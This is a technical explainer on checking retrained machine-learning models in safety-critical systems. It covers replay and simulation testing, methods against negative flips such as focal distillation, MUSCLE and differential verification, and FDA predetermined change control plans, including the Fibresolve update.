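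The images soon become wrong too. If the new version drives 1 m/s faster than the old one, after three seconds it should be 3 m further along the road, but the recorded camera images still come from the old position. A log also contains only the situations the old version's driving led to. A new version that accepts narrower gaps in traffic will create situations the old one avoided, and the log may hold few examples of them.

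Repeated use weakens a log as evidence. If a team corrects each failure found in replay and adds the scene to the training data, later versions will pass that scene whether or not they handle similar ones. After enough releases, a perfect score shows mainly that the team has fixed the failures it already found. The team needs some recorded data that it never uses for training or for choosing between versions, and it has to replace that data as it learns from the results.

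### Simulation

In a simulator, unlike in a log, the traffic responds to the new version. Testers can also run both versions through the same scenario many times and produce rare situations on demand. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing ordinary test driving with simulation, accelerated tests and limited trials on real roads. They warn that even all of these together may not establish a vehicle's safety before the public uses it.

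Concentrating on difficult situations is a legitimate way to save testing time. Suppose 1% of a car's encounters are with pedestrians at dusk. Then 300,000 ordinary encounters would include about 3,000 of these, and a simulator can run those 3,000 directly. If the car never fails, the upper limit on its failure rate in such encounters is 1 in 1,000. Because they make up only 1% of real encounters, these failures would add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate.

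Salako and colleagues explain when a clean record under such difficult conditions also supports a claim about normal use. Let tᵢ be the share of real demands that are of type i, sᵢ the share in the test, and qᵢ the probability that the system fails on that type. The system's failure rate is Σ tᵢqᵢ in use and Σ sᵢqᵢ in the test. The test is harder than real use if it gives more weight to the types on which the system fails most. It must also represent each type faithfully, so that every qᵢ is the same in the test as on the road.

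Retraining can break the first condition. Suppose the old version failed most often at dusk, so the team set half of its simulated encounters at dusk. The test therefore overestimated the old version's failure rate on the road. The new version fails only once in 100,000 dusk encounters, but it has become worse at recognising road workers by day and fails once in 10,000 daytime encounters. Its failure rate on the road is about 9.9 in 100,000, but the same test underestimates it at 5.5 because half of the simulated encounters are at dusk, when the new version fails less often.

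Errors in the simulator break the second condition. The simulator may give every pedestrian the same radar signature, as SMIRK's did, render rain too neatly or make other drivers too polite. If a team simulates 300 million miles without a fatal accident, the upper limit on the fatal accident rate is 1 in 100 million miles, but only in the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out a situation that occurs once in a million real miles and always causes a fatal accident, the true rate is at least a hundred times the limit, and simulating more miles will not reveal it.

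Comparing two versions in a simulator is easier than measuring an absolute rate, because some simulator errors affect both equally and cancel out. But a team that trains the new version on simulated images may improve its performance in the simulator more than on the road. To check for this, the team has to compare simulated results with real ones, and it has very few real examples of the worst accidents.

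### The dispute over statistical claims

Some safety engineers doubt that failure statistics belong in a software safety case. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle learned components, because engineers cannot analyse how these components work internally. Statistical methods could in theory fill the gap, but he describes their use for safety-related software as "controversial".

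The main argument for statistical testing is that it does not require anyone to understand the inside of the model. The usual alternatives, such as reviewing code and tracing it to requirements, reveal little about a network with millions of weights. Statistics also show how weak the evidence is. For example, a record of 210,000 hours without a failure gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1.4 per 100,000 hours, which is less reassuring than the total number of hours.

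The oldest objection is that statistical evidence cannot show that a system meets the strictest safety targets. Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. The objection is a reason not to rely on statistics alone for deaths. It is weaker for injuries and minor crashes, which are frequent enough for a large fleet to measure.

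A more damaging objection for learned systems is that failures are not independent. Every car in a fleet runs the same model, so one unfamiliar condition can affect them all at once. Suppose a detector fails in freezing fog, which covers the fleet's city on one day in 60. A version used for 42 days has a 49% chance of never encountering it. If it never does, the 210,000 clean hours contain no evidence about freezing fog, even with ten times as many cars in the same city. Keeping the version for 180 days would reduce the chance to about 5%. Slower releases and larger fleets give the same limit in the formula, but slower releases expose a version to more kinds of weather.

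*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses the mathematical part of this problem by deriving conservative results without assuming independence, but those results can't make up for the foggy days missing from the test record.

Another objection is that the failure rate leaves out relevant information. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, warns against comparing cars that drive in low-risk conditions with averages for human drivers that include high-risk conditions. It also argues that concentrations of risk matter, including when a new technology moves risk from one group of people to another.

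The evidence is also weaker for smaller groups. If road workers are present in 1% of the fleet's hours, each version has only 2,100 hours with them. The upper limit on the rate of failures involving road workers is then 3 / 2,100, or about 143 per 100,000 of those hours, which is a hundred times higher than the limit for the fleet as a whole.

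## Can a new version be trained or proved not to break what worked?

Old test results are a poor guide to a retrained model partly because ordinary training does nothing to keep the two versions' answers the same. Developers can train the new version with a penalty for disagreeing with the old one, and they can sometimes prove that the two behave alike. Training with a penalty works on large models but doesn't guarantee anything about untested cases. Proofs cover every case in a stated range, but they are mostly limited to small networks or small parts of large ones.

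### Positive-congruent training

Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct labels. Yan and colleagues, then at Amazon, add a second term that measures how far the new model's outputs are from the old model's. They call this positive-congruent training, because it aims to make the new model agree with the old one where the old one was right. The loss for one training example is

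L = L₀ + λ (α + βc) D.

L₀ is the ordinary loss, D is the distance between the two models' outputs, and c is 1 if the old model classified the example correctly and 0 otherwise. λ scales the whole second term, α is a weight on every example, and β is an extra weight on examples the old model got right.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another, and Yan and colleagues call their weighted version focal distillation. In their main test, λ is 1, α is 1 and β is 5, and D is half the squared difference between the models' raw scores. Suppose the new model's score differs from the old one's by 0.2 on each of two images, so that D is 0.02 for both. If the old model was right about the first image and wrong about the second, the penalties are 0.12 and 0.02, so the new model is penalized six times as heavily for departing from a right answer as for departing from a wrong one.

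When the image classifier ResNet-18 was retrained on ImageNet, the best setting of focal distillation reduced negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of the test images, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. That is 409 fewer negative flips and 18 more errors per 10,000 images.

| α | β | Negative flips | New model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (ordinary training) | 6.44% | 30.29% |
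| 0 | 1 | 5.25% | 31.52% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| 1 | 5 | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| 1 | 20 | 6.94% | 33.55% |

The new model has to imitate the old one on all the examples, with extra weight on those the old one got right. Too much extra weight removes the benefit. Yan and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, counting those examples twice in the ordinary loss. This reduced flips only to 5.72% on ImageNet, but raised them from 7.77% to 11.07% on photographs of plants and animals.

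With larger updates, the method can raise the error rate considerably. When an update combined a bigger network with more training data, focal distillation reduced flips from 3.56% to 2.34% but raised the error rate from 23.81% to 28.56%. In 10,000 images, that would mean 122 fewer flips but 475 more errors overall, which could make sense only if the flips were much more dangerous than the other errors.

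The method also did little when the new model had to learn more classes. Doubling the number of classes from 500 to 1,000 caused flips on 8.05% of the images from the original classes, and focal distillation reduced this only to 7.07%. Each added class is another label the model can wrongly assign, so a detector that learns to recognise cyclists, for example, can start to mistake pedestrians for them.

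### Churn

Churn is the share of cases on which two versions give different outputs, whether those outputs are right or wrong. The simplest way to reduce it is ordinary distillation, in which the new model is trained to imitate the old one with equal weight on every example (α = 1, β = 0). This prevented fewer flips than focal distillation and lowered accuracy more, probably because the new model also copied the old one's mistakes.

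A team may still want low churn if other parts of the system depend on how the old model behaved. In SMIRK, for example, a change in the detector's scores would require a new confidence threshold.

People adapt to a model's mistakes too. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) argues that if an update can't correct a wrong answer, it should at least not replace it with a different wrong answer, because users may have learned to work around the old one. This argument is weaker for safety-critical systems, because a mistake can also harm people who haven't learned to work around it, such as a pedestrian who doesn't know, as the driver may, that a car brakes late in fog.

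*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Xie et al., 2026) first states the problem as a strict constraint, under which the negative flip rate must be zero or below a chosen value. It then replaces the constraint with a distillation penalty to make training practical. Because the penalty discourages flips without limiting them, the trained model's rate can still exceed the chosen value, so the developer has to measure it after training.

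### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs the system averages. Averaging cancels some of the differences between copies that started from different random weights. Yan and colleagues compared two ensembles, each with 16 separately trained copies of ResNet-18. Only 1.70% of the test images flipped, and the error rate was about 26%, compared with 30% for a single copy.

Adding more copies soon stopped reducing the error rate, but the flip rate kept falling. However, 16 networks need about 16 times as much computing as one. SMIRK has to process at least ten images a second, so an ensemble that large would probably be too slow for it. The 1.70% figure also depends on the old version being an ensemble, so it does not apply to a team that has already released a single model.

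Developers can avoid most of the computation needed to run an ensemble. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* reports that averaging the weights of several new models into one model, called a soup, prevented as many flips as averaging their outputs. It also describes ELODI, a method that trains a single model to imitate an ensemble.

Developers can also run the old and new versions together and choose between their answers. If a car brakes whenever either version reports a pedestrian, it keeps all of the old version's detections, but it also brakes for both versions' false alarms.

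### Replay

The usual precaution against catastrophic forgetting is replay, which means reusing some or all of the old training data in later training. A well-known method, A-GEM, goes further by comparing each training step with a sample of stored examples and removing the part of the step that would increase the average error on them.

A new model can get many examples wrong that the old one got right, even when it trains on all the old model's data. In one experiment by Yan and colleagues, the old model trained on half the images in each ImageNet class and the new one on all of them. The error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 3.98% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. Adding focal distillation reduced this to 2.85% but also lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

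Replaying a few examples may protect only those examples, as the invented two-weight detector shows. Both of its weights start at 0.4, and it reports a pedestrian when the score is 0.5 or more. Suppose the developer trains it to raise the child's score to 0.50 and replays the bollard to keep its score at 0.44. The only weights that produce both scores are 0.6 for uprightness and −0.5 for size.

| Object | Upright | Size | Old score | New score |
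|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Bollard (replayed) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Adult (not replayed) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The new detector finds the child and still ignores the bollard, but it no longer finds the adult. A real network has millions of weights and can usually satisfy many more requirements at once, but the developer still has to choose which examples to store.

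### MUSCLE for language models

Many companies build products on a language model that another organisation trained. They leave the base model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one task such as summarising conversations. When the supplier releases a new base model, the companies have to train new adapters, and some answers that used to be right become wrong.

Echterhoff and colleagues, mostly at Apple, designed MUSCLE to reduce these flips. It starts with an adapter trained for the new base model in the usual way, then trains a copy of that adapter further on the same task, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the copy predicts the correct next token, training moves its output closer to that of the new model with the original adapter, and when the prediction is wrong, closer to the old model's output. The old model is needed only during training,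 so the product costs no more to run.

The best result was for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding. The flip rate fell by about 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10%, and accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%.

Part of that reduction comes from the higher accuracy, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. MUSCLE's reduction is about 21% when measured against the flip rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. Extra training may also explain some of the gain. Echterhoff and colleagues compared several forms of MUSCLE on another test, but did not include an adapter trained for longer in the usual way.

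Results were worse when the new base model was much better than the old one. From Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, MUSCLE slightly increased the flip rate on HellaSwag. Phi 1 answered only 3.4% of school mathematics questions correctly, so imitating it could do little to improve the new model, and the new model's accuracy fell by three percentage points.

| Update | Method | Flips without it | Flips with it | Change in accuracy (points) |
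|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, retrained | Focal distillation | 6.44% | 2.35% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-18, retrained | Ensembles of 16 | 6.44% | 1.70% | +4.3 |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | Focal distillation | 4.89% | 2.90% | −0.5 |
| Bigger network and more data | Focal distillation | 3.56% | 2.34% | −4.8 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, HellaSwag | MUSCLE | 10.27% | 6.10% | +6.6 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, HellaSwag | MUSCLE | 3.09% | 3.33% | −0.2 |
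| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, mathematics | MUSCLE | 5.88% | 4.17% | +2.5 |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, mathematics | MUSCLE | 2.01% | 1.97% | −3.0 |

These models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 7 billion weights. Echterhoff and colleagues did not test updates that change how the model divides text into tokens, such as the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

None of the single-model methods removed all the flips. The developer can't easily find those that remain, because Sheng and Lu found no signal that identifies likely flips in every kind of task. These methods minimise an average over all the examples, so even at a flip rate of 2.35%, the flips could include most of the road workers in a test set.

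### Proving that two versions stay close

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many. For example, it can cover every image that differs from a given photograph by at most three shades of grey in each pixel. Differential verification applies this idea to updates. Let f be the old network, f′ the new one and X a range of inputs. The aim is to prove that

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X,

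where ε is the largest difference the team will accept.

Working out the highest and lowest output of each network separately and then subtracting gives very loose limits on how much the outputs can differ, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, tested whether two existing verification tools could prove that a network behaves like an exact copy of itself. One could not, and the other gave no answer after several hours. ReluDiff, which tracks the difference between the networks at every neuron, proved it in less than a second.

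An invented detector with two neurons shows how this works. Its inputs are uprightness u and size s, each between 0 and 1. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, and a score of 0.5 or more means a pedestrian. An update changes one weight in each neuron:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
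| First neuron | max(0, 2u + s) | max(0, 2.1u + s) |
| Second neuron | max(0, u − s) | max(0, u − 1.1s) |

Taken separately, the old score lies between −1 and 3 and the new one between −1 and 3.1. Subtracting these ranges shows only that the score changes by between −4 and 4.1, which is too wide a range to be useful.

Differential verification starts from the changed weights:

1. The total in the first neuron changes by 0.1u, which lies between 0 and 0.1. The total is never negative, so the neuron's output changes by the same amount.
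2. The total in the second neuron changes by −0.1s, which lies between −0.1 and 0. Replacing negative totals with zero can shrink this change but can't enlarge it or reverse its direction.
3. The score is the first output minus the second, so it changes by at least 0 − 0 = 0 and at most 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2.

The new score is therefore never lower than the old one, so the new version can't miss a pedestrian that the old version found. It can raise a new false alarm only for an object that the old version scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Ordinary tests couldn't establish this for every possible input, however many were run.

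The limit of 0.2 is slightly too cautious, since the largest possible change is about 0.19. In a deep network, such errors accumulate from layer to layer. If the final limit is too loose, ReluDiff divides the range of inputs into smaller parts and analyses each one separately. It divides the range of whichever input it estimates contributes most to the difference between the networks.

Paulsen and colleagues tried to prove 842 such statements about 49 networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, read handwritten digits or recognise human activities. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, and neither of the other tools proved more than 413. The largest network had 4,096 neurons between its inputs and outputs. ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 statements about this network within 30 minutes each when every pixel of an image could vary by three shades of grey. It proved all 100 when only three pixels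 could vary.

In all these experiments, the update only reduced the weights from 32 bits to 16, which changes each weight very little. Retraining from a new random start is much harder to analyse this way. The old and new networks can have equal accuracy but completely different weights, so comparing the first neuron of one with the first neuron of the other may be meaningless.

### Proving that decisions stay the same

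A small change in scores can change the decision. In the collision-avoidance networks, the action with the lowest score becomes the advice to the pilot. If every score can change by up to 0.05, two actions whose scores are less than 0.1 apart can switch order.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, studied the stronger requirement that both versions always choose the same class. They proved that checking this is coNP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in worst-case running time as networks get larger. Checking the older requirement, that scores stay close, is equally hard in the worst case, but tracking the differences helps a great deal in practice. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking them does not help prove that the classes match, and argue that this is a basic limitation of the approach.

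They therefore propose a weaker requirement, that the new version must choose the same class wherever the old version was confident. Their tool, VeryDiff, proved more than four times as many statements of this kind as a leading general-purpose verifier. On networks that classify particle collisions for the physics laboratory CERN, it was typically over 300 times faster.

The weaker requirement leaves out cases where the old version was unsure, and Sheng and Lu found that flips in multiple-choice tests mostly occurred in those cases. Proving that the requirement holds would still be valuable for SMIRK if the detector were confident about nearly all pedestrians, which the team could check by testing. But a new version that met the requirement would keep any mistake the old version made with confidence.

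### Reusing an old proof

A team may care more that the new version still meets a particular requirement than that it resembles the old one. Incremental verification checks the requirement again on the new version, but saves time by reusing the structure of the earlier proof.

Many verifiers split the problem into cases. The verifier first calculates a conservative bound on the network's output. If the bound is too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier picks a neuron and analyses separately the cases where its total input is negative and where it isn't. Each case is easier to analyse, and the verifier splits it again if necessary. This produces a tree of cases that, at worst, doubles in size with each additional neuron.

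Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that the trees for two similar networks are often almost the same. Their tool, IVAN, starts the new proof with the old tree and removes the divisions that helped least. In their small example, the original proof and a new proof from scratch each needed nine calculations of a limit. Reusing the tree reduced this to five, and also removing the unhelpful divisions reduced it to three.

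IVAN recalculates the limits with the new weights, so reusing the tree can't make a false statement appear true. On average, it was 2.4 times faster than verifying the new version from scratch for networks that classify small images, and 3.8 times faster for the collision-avoidance networks. The two versions must have the same architecture, and the speedup will probably shrink as the difference between their weights grows.

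These gains reduce the time needed to repeat a proof for each release, but they don't make much larger networks provable. If each additional neuron doubles the work, a tool that is 2.4 times faster can handle just over one more neuron in the same time.

### Certified regions of weights

All these proofs start after the new version has been trained. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead start by finding a range of safe values for every weight, then allow any later training that keeps the weights within those ranges. Research on safe policy improvement has a similar aim for learning controllers.

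They call the whole set of ranges a locally invariant domain. It contains the current weights, and every combination of weights inside it meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on the original task. A domain that contained only the current weights would be safe but useless, because it would forbid all updates. The method therefore looks for the largest domain it can certify:

1. Give each weight a lower and an upper limit around its current value.
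2. Pass each test example through the network using these ranges instead of single numbers. This gives a range for the score of every class.
3. Assume the worst, which is that the correct class gets its lowest score and every other class gets its highest. Count the example as safe only if the correct class still wins.
4. Widen the ranges as long as enough examples remain safe, and narrow them if too few do.

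The last step is an optimisation that rewards large ranges and adds a penalty when the estimated accuracy falls below the limit. It has to use a smoothed version of accuracy, because true accuracy changes in jumps. The researchers then check the finished domain against true accuracy, so an error in the search can't produce a false certificate.

The software can then keep an update inside the domain simply by moving any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit after a training step. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training method, so it would hold even if somebody chose the data to cause harm.

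The two-weight detector can illustrate this too. Suppose the developer wants a guarantee that it will always find the adult, who measures 1.0 for uprightness and 0.6 for size, and always ignore the bollard, which measures 0.9 and 0.2. The ranges in this table are safe:

| Weight | Current value | Certified range | After training on the child | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | 0.40 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
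| Size | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The adult's lowest possible score is 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.53, and the bollard's highest is 0.9 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.486. Without the correction, training on the child would make the detector report the bollard. With the correction, the child scores 0.524 and the bollard 0.48, so the detector reports the child and not the bollard. But the score of a signpost that measures 1.0 and 0.15 rises from 0.46 to 0.503, which causes a false alarm, because the signpost was not among the certified examples.

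The certificate identifies particular examples that no permitted update can break. A safety team could require these examples to include every road worker in the verification set, or could set a separate accuracy limit for road workers. Each extra requirement would shrink the domain and leave less room for learning.

A certificate for a set of examples supports only a statistical claim about other examples. If the team tests the domain on N new examples and wants 95% confidence, it has to subtract √(ln 20 / (2N)) from the certified accuracy. With 1,000 examples, this is about 3.9 percentage points, so 90% on the test examples supports a claim of at least 86.1% in general. With 10,000 examples, it is 1.2 points.

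This calculation assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the conditions in which the system will work, so drift can invalidate it. The examples must also not have been used to choose the domain. The algorithm that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give uses the same data to train the model and to compute the domain, so a team following it would need a fresh set of examples for the final certificate.

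### What the certified updates could learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on models that learned several tasks in succession. One was a small network, with two convolutional layers and one other layer, that learned to recognize the ten handwritten digits in five pairs. The researchers certified the entire network. On average, the method was competitive in accuracy with established methods for preventing forgetting, and unlike most of them, it guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

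The guarantee can limit how well a model learns new tasks. In the hardest version of the digit test, the model has to distinguish all the digits it has seen so far. After learning the first pair, a model confined to the basic domain reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a sample of the second pair in advance to decide which weights to give the most room to change. Developers can do this only if they know what the next update will contain, which rules it out for unexpected faults.

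The largest domain was often not the most useful, because the search tended to give wide ranges to weights that hardly affected the output and narrow ones to weights the next task needed. The researchers therefore saved several smaller domains during the search and chose among them when the next task arrived. Storing old examples also helped, because the researchers could then compute a new domain around the updated weights. With many stored examples, their method outperformed A-GEM on the hardest digit test.

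Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 20 seconds for A-GEM. The extra time is modest for a guarantee, but it is a poor guide to how long much larger models would take.

For larger models, the researchers certified only the final part. With ResNet-18 and a standard set of small photographs, they kept the main network fixed and updated only the classifier at the end. They did the same with text models from companies including OpenAI and Voyage AI. Each model turned comments into lists of numbers, and a single trainable layer used these to classify the comments as hate speech or not. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original comments while that layer learned from five other collections of comments, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new task.

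The language model itself never changed, so this supports a narrower claim than the one Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues draw from it, that such guarantees can work in real language systems. The ranges become looser with each layer, so in a deep network the method may have to keep the early layers almost unchanged. That would allow small adjustments to an existing skill but might prevent the model from learning to recognise something new.

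### Which updates a proof can cover

ReluDiff's digit reader, with 4,096 neurons and about 4 million weights, is the largest network in these update studies that has a reported size and proofs covering all its layers. SMIRK's detector has only about twice as many weights, but it applies them at many positions in each image. It therefore has far more neurons, and neurons are what make the proof difficult. Current language models are larger still, with at least a thousand times as many weights.

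A proof also needs a requirement stated mathematically, such as "the new score differs from the old one by less than 0.2." "The system finds every pedestrian" can't be stated this way, because nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain a pedestrian. Researchers avoid this problem by proving statements about small variations of known images, or by comparing the new version with the old. Neither approach covers a pedestrian in a pose or outfit unlike any in the test set.

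The choice of method depends on the kind of update. If the SMIRK team only converted its detector to lower precision for an onboard computer, the weights would barely change, and differential verification would suit this update once it could handle a network that large. If the team retrained the detector to recognise children, it could use focal distillation and replay the old images, but it would still have to rerun all the verification tests.

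## Which changes do regulators allow without a new approval?

A developer that has retrained a model and rerun every test may still need permission to release it. Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and aircraft approve a particular version of a product, and the law in each field sets its own criteria for which later changes need a new approval. The most detailed rules for retrained models come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can approve some future changes in advance.

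### The default rule for medical devices

The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer that later changes the device generally has to make another submission. The exact test for whether a change requires one depends on how the device reached the market.

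Most AI devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any major change in the device's intended use and for any change that "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which has a stricter test for changes because the effect on safety or effectiveness does not have to be significant.

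The word "could" matters for learned models because a manufacturer can seldom rule out a significant effect before retraining, which can alter the output for almost any input. A manufacturer that retrained every month might therefore need a new submission every month.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve planned changes along with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which states what it may change later and how it will test each change. If it then makes a listed change exactly as the plan describes, it only has to record the change in its own quality system. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance and replaced a December 2024 edition with the same title. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the new edition keeps the same decision process and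 also includes six example devices, as the earlier one did.

The guidance isn't binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach. But departing from an authorised plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, which allows the FDA to seize it or go to court. Deciding not to make a planned change doesn't count as a departure.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer list only a small number of specific changes that it can test. The description must also state how often updates will happen, whether software will apply them without human review, and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

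The second part, the modification protocol, covers four stages of the work:

- Data: how the manufacturer will collect and label new examples, and how it will keep the test data away from the people and software that train the model.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift.
- Evaluation: the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, all fixed in advance.
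- Release: how the manufacturer will install the update, inform users and monitor the results. The FDA also asks whether there is a plan for returning to the previous version.

The evaluation has to compare the new version with both the latest version and the original one. Suppose a plan allowed each update to lose up to two percentage points of accuracy compared with the latest version, and every update lost 1.5. After four updates, the device would have lost six points without failing a test. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original would stop the second update, when the total loss reached three points.

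If a new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out. It may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test is reasonable after an equipment fault, but it also gives a bad model another chance to pass. A model with a 5% chance of passing each test by luck has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three tests on fresh data.

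The third part, the impact assessment, describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the planned tests address those risks, how one change might affect another, and the combined effect of all the changes. It resembles the change impact analysis that engineers use to maintain a safety case. But the manufacturer writes it before the new model exists, so it can cover only expected effects.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't resolve a problem with the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and the FDA may authorise the device without it. Changing an authorised plan usually requires another submission.

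### A monitor with fewer false alarms

In one of the FDA's invented examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects. The FDA writes the original sensitivity as y% and the largest acceptable loss as z%.

Suppose the original model's sensitivity is 90% and the largest acceptable loss is three points. The new model must raise significantly fewer false alarms and be non-inferior in sensitivity, which means the whole confidence interval for the change in sensitivity must lie above −3 points. If the measured change is −0.5 points and the interval runs from −2 to +1, the model meets the sensitivity requirement. If the measured change is the same but the interval runs from −4 to +3, the model fails because the test was too small to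 rule out an unacceptable loss.

In the FDA's first scenario, the model passes, and the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version. In the second, the retrained model keeps the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

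This surprise was useful, and the manufacturer noticed it. Retraining can also produce harmful surprises, and the plan protects against them only if one of its tests happens to reveal them.

The other five examples draw the line in similar places:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
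| Ventilator advice | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Retraining that makes detection more accurate | A claim of better performance in a subset of children |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting air around a collapsed lung |
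| Cancer imaging | Faster processing with equivalent accuracy | Patients outside the intended population, or a different dose of the imaging drug |

The ventilator example is the strictest. The plan listed the change, and the new model may have been better, but the manufacturer could not determine the right answers the way it had promised. FDA approval of a plan therefore covers the method as well as the result.

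A plan can't change what a device is for. It usually can't change which patients or conditions the approval covers either, because the FDA considers most such changes too difficult to judge in advance.

### Fibresolve, an update made under a plan

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version. Staff of IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve, co-wrote the paper.

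Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 if any of these is missing. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
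| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points on either measure. The confidence intervals for the changes ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points and from −0.5 to +3.7 points, so version 2 passed easily.

The two versions disagreed about ten patients. The published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about the other two. One of those two patients had the disease, and version 2 missed it. The negative flip rate was therefore 2 in 300, or 0.7%, which is low compared with the rates researchers have measured after ordinary retraining.

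Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also report a McNemar test with a p-value of 1.00, which means no sign of a difference. But this test seems to compare how many patients each version flagged as having the disease, and both flagged 63. Two versions can flag the same number of patients and still differ greatly in accuracy. Only the newer version was right for eight patients, and only the older version was right for two. A McNemar test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could still be due to chance.

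The 10-point margin is wide for a device that identifies only 41% of patients with the disease. A version that identified 32% could pass, given a large enough test, even though it would miss more than a fifth of the patients version 1 had found. Version 2 did not need such a wide margin, but a later version might.

The results for smaller groups are less reassuring. According to the paper, the plan required IMVARIA to confirm before release that version 2 was no worse than version 1 in each subgroup. Yet the paper calls its subgroup results exploratory and says they can't support claims about any particular group. Among patients who had the disease but still had near-normal lung capacity, each version identified only 11.8%, and a rule that the new version must be no worse than the old one leaves such a weakness in place.

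IMVARIA avoided a new clinical study by reusing the same 300 patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that updates could otherwise take years to reach patients, but they don't report how long this update took. However, the same patients become weaker evidence with each update, as a replayed driving log does.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have followed IMVARIA. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

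Two other studies together found 50 devices with plans in two years, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025 alone. Inconsistent FDA records may explain part of the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the FDA's database and published summaries disagreed, and the researchers had to decide between them by hand.

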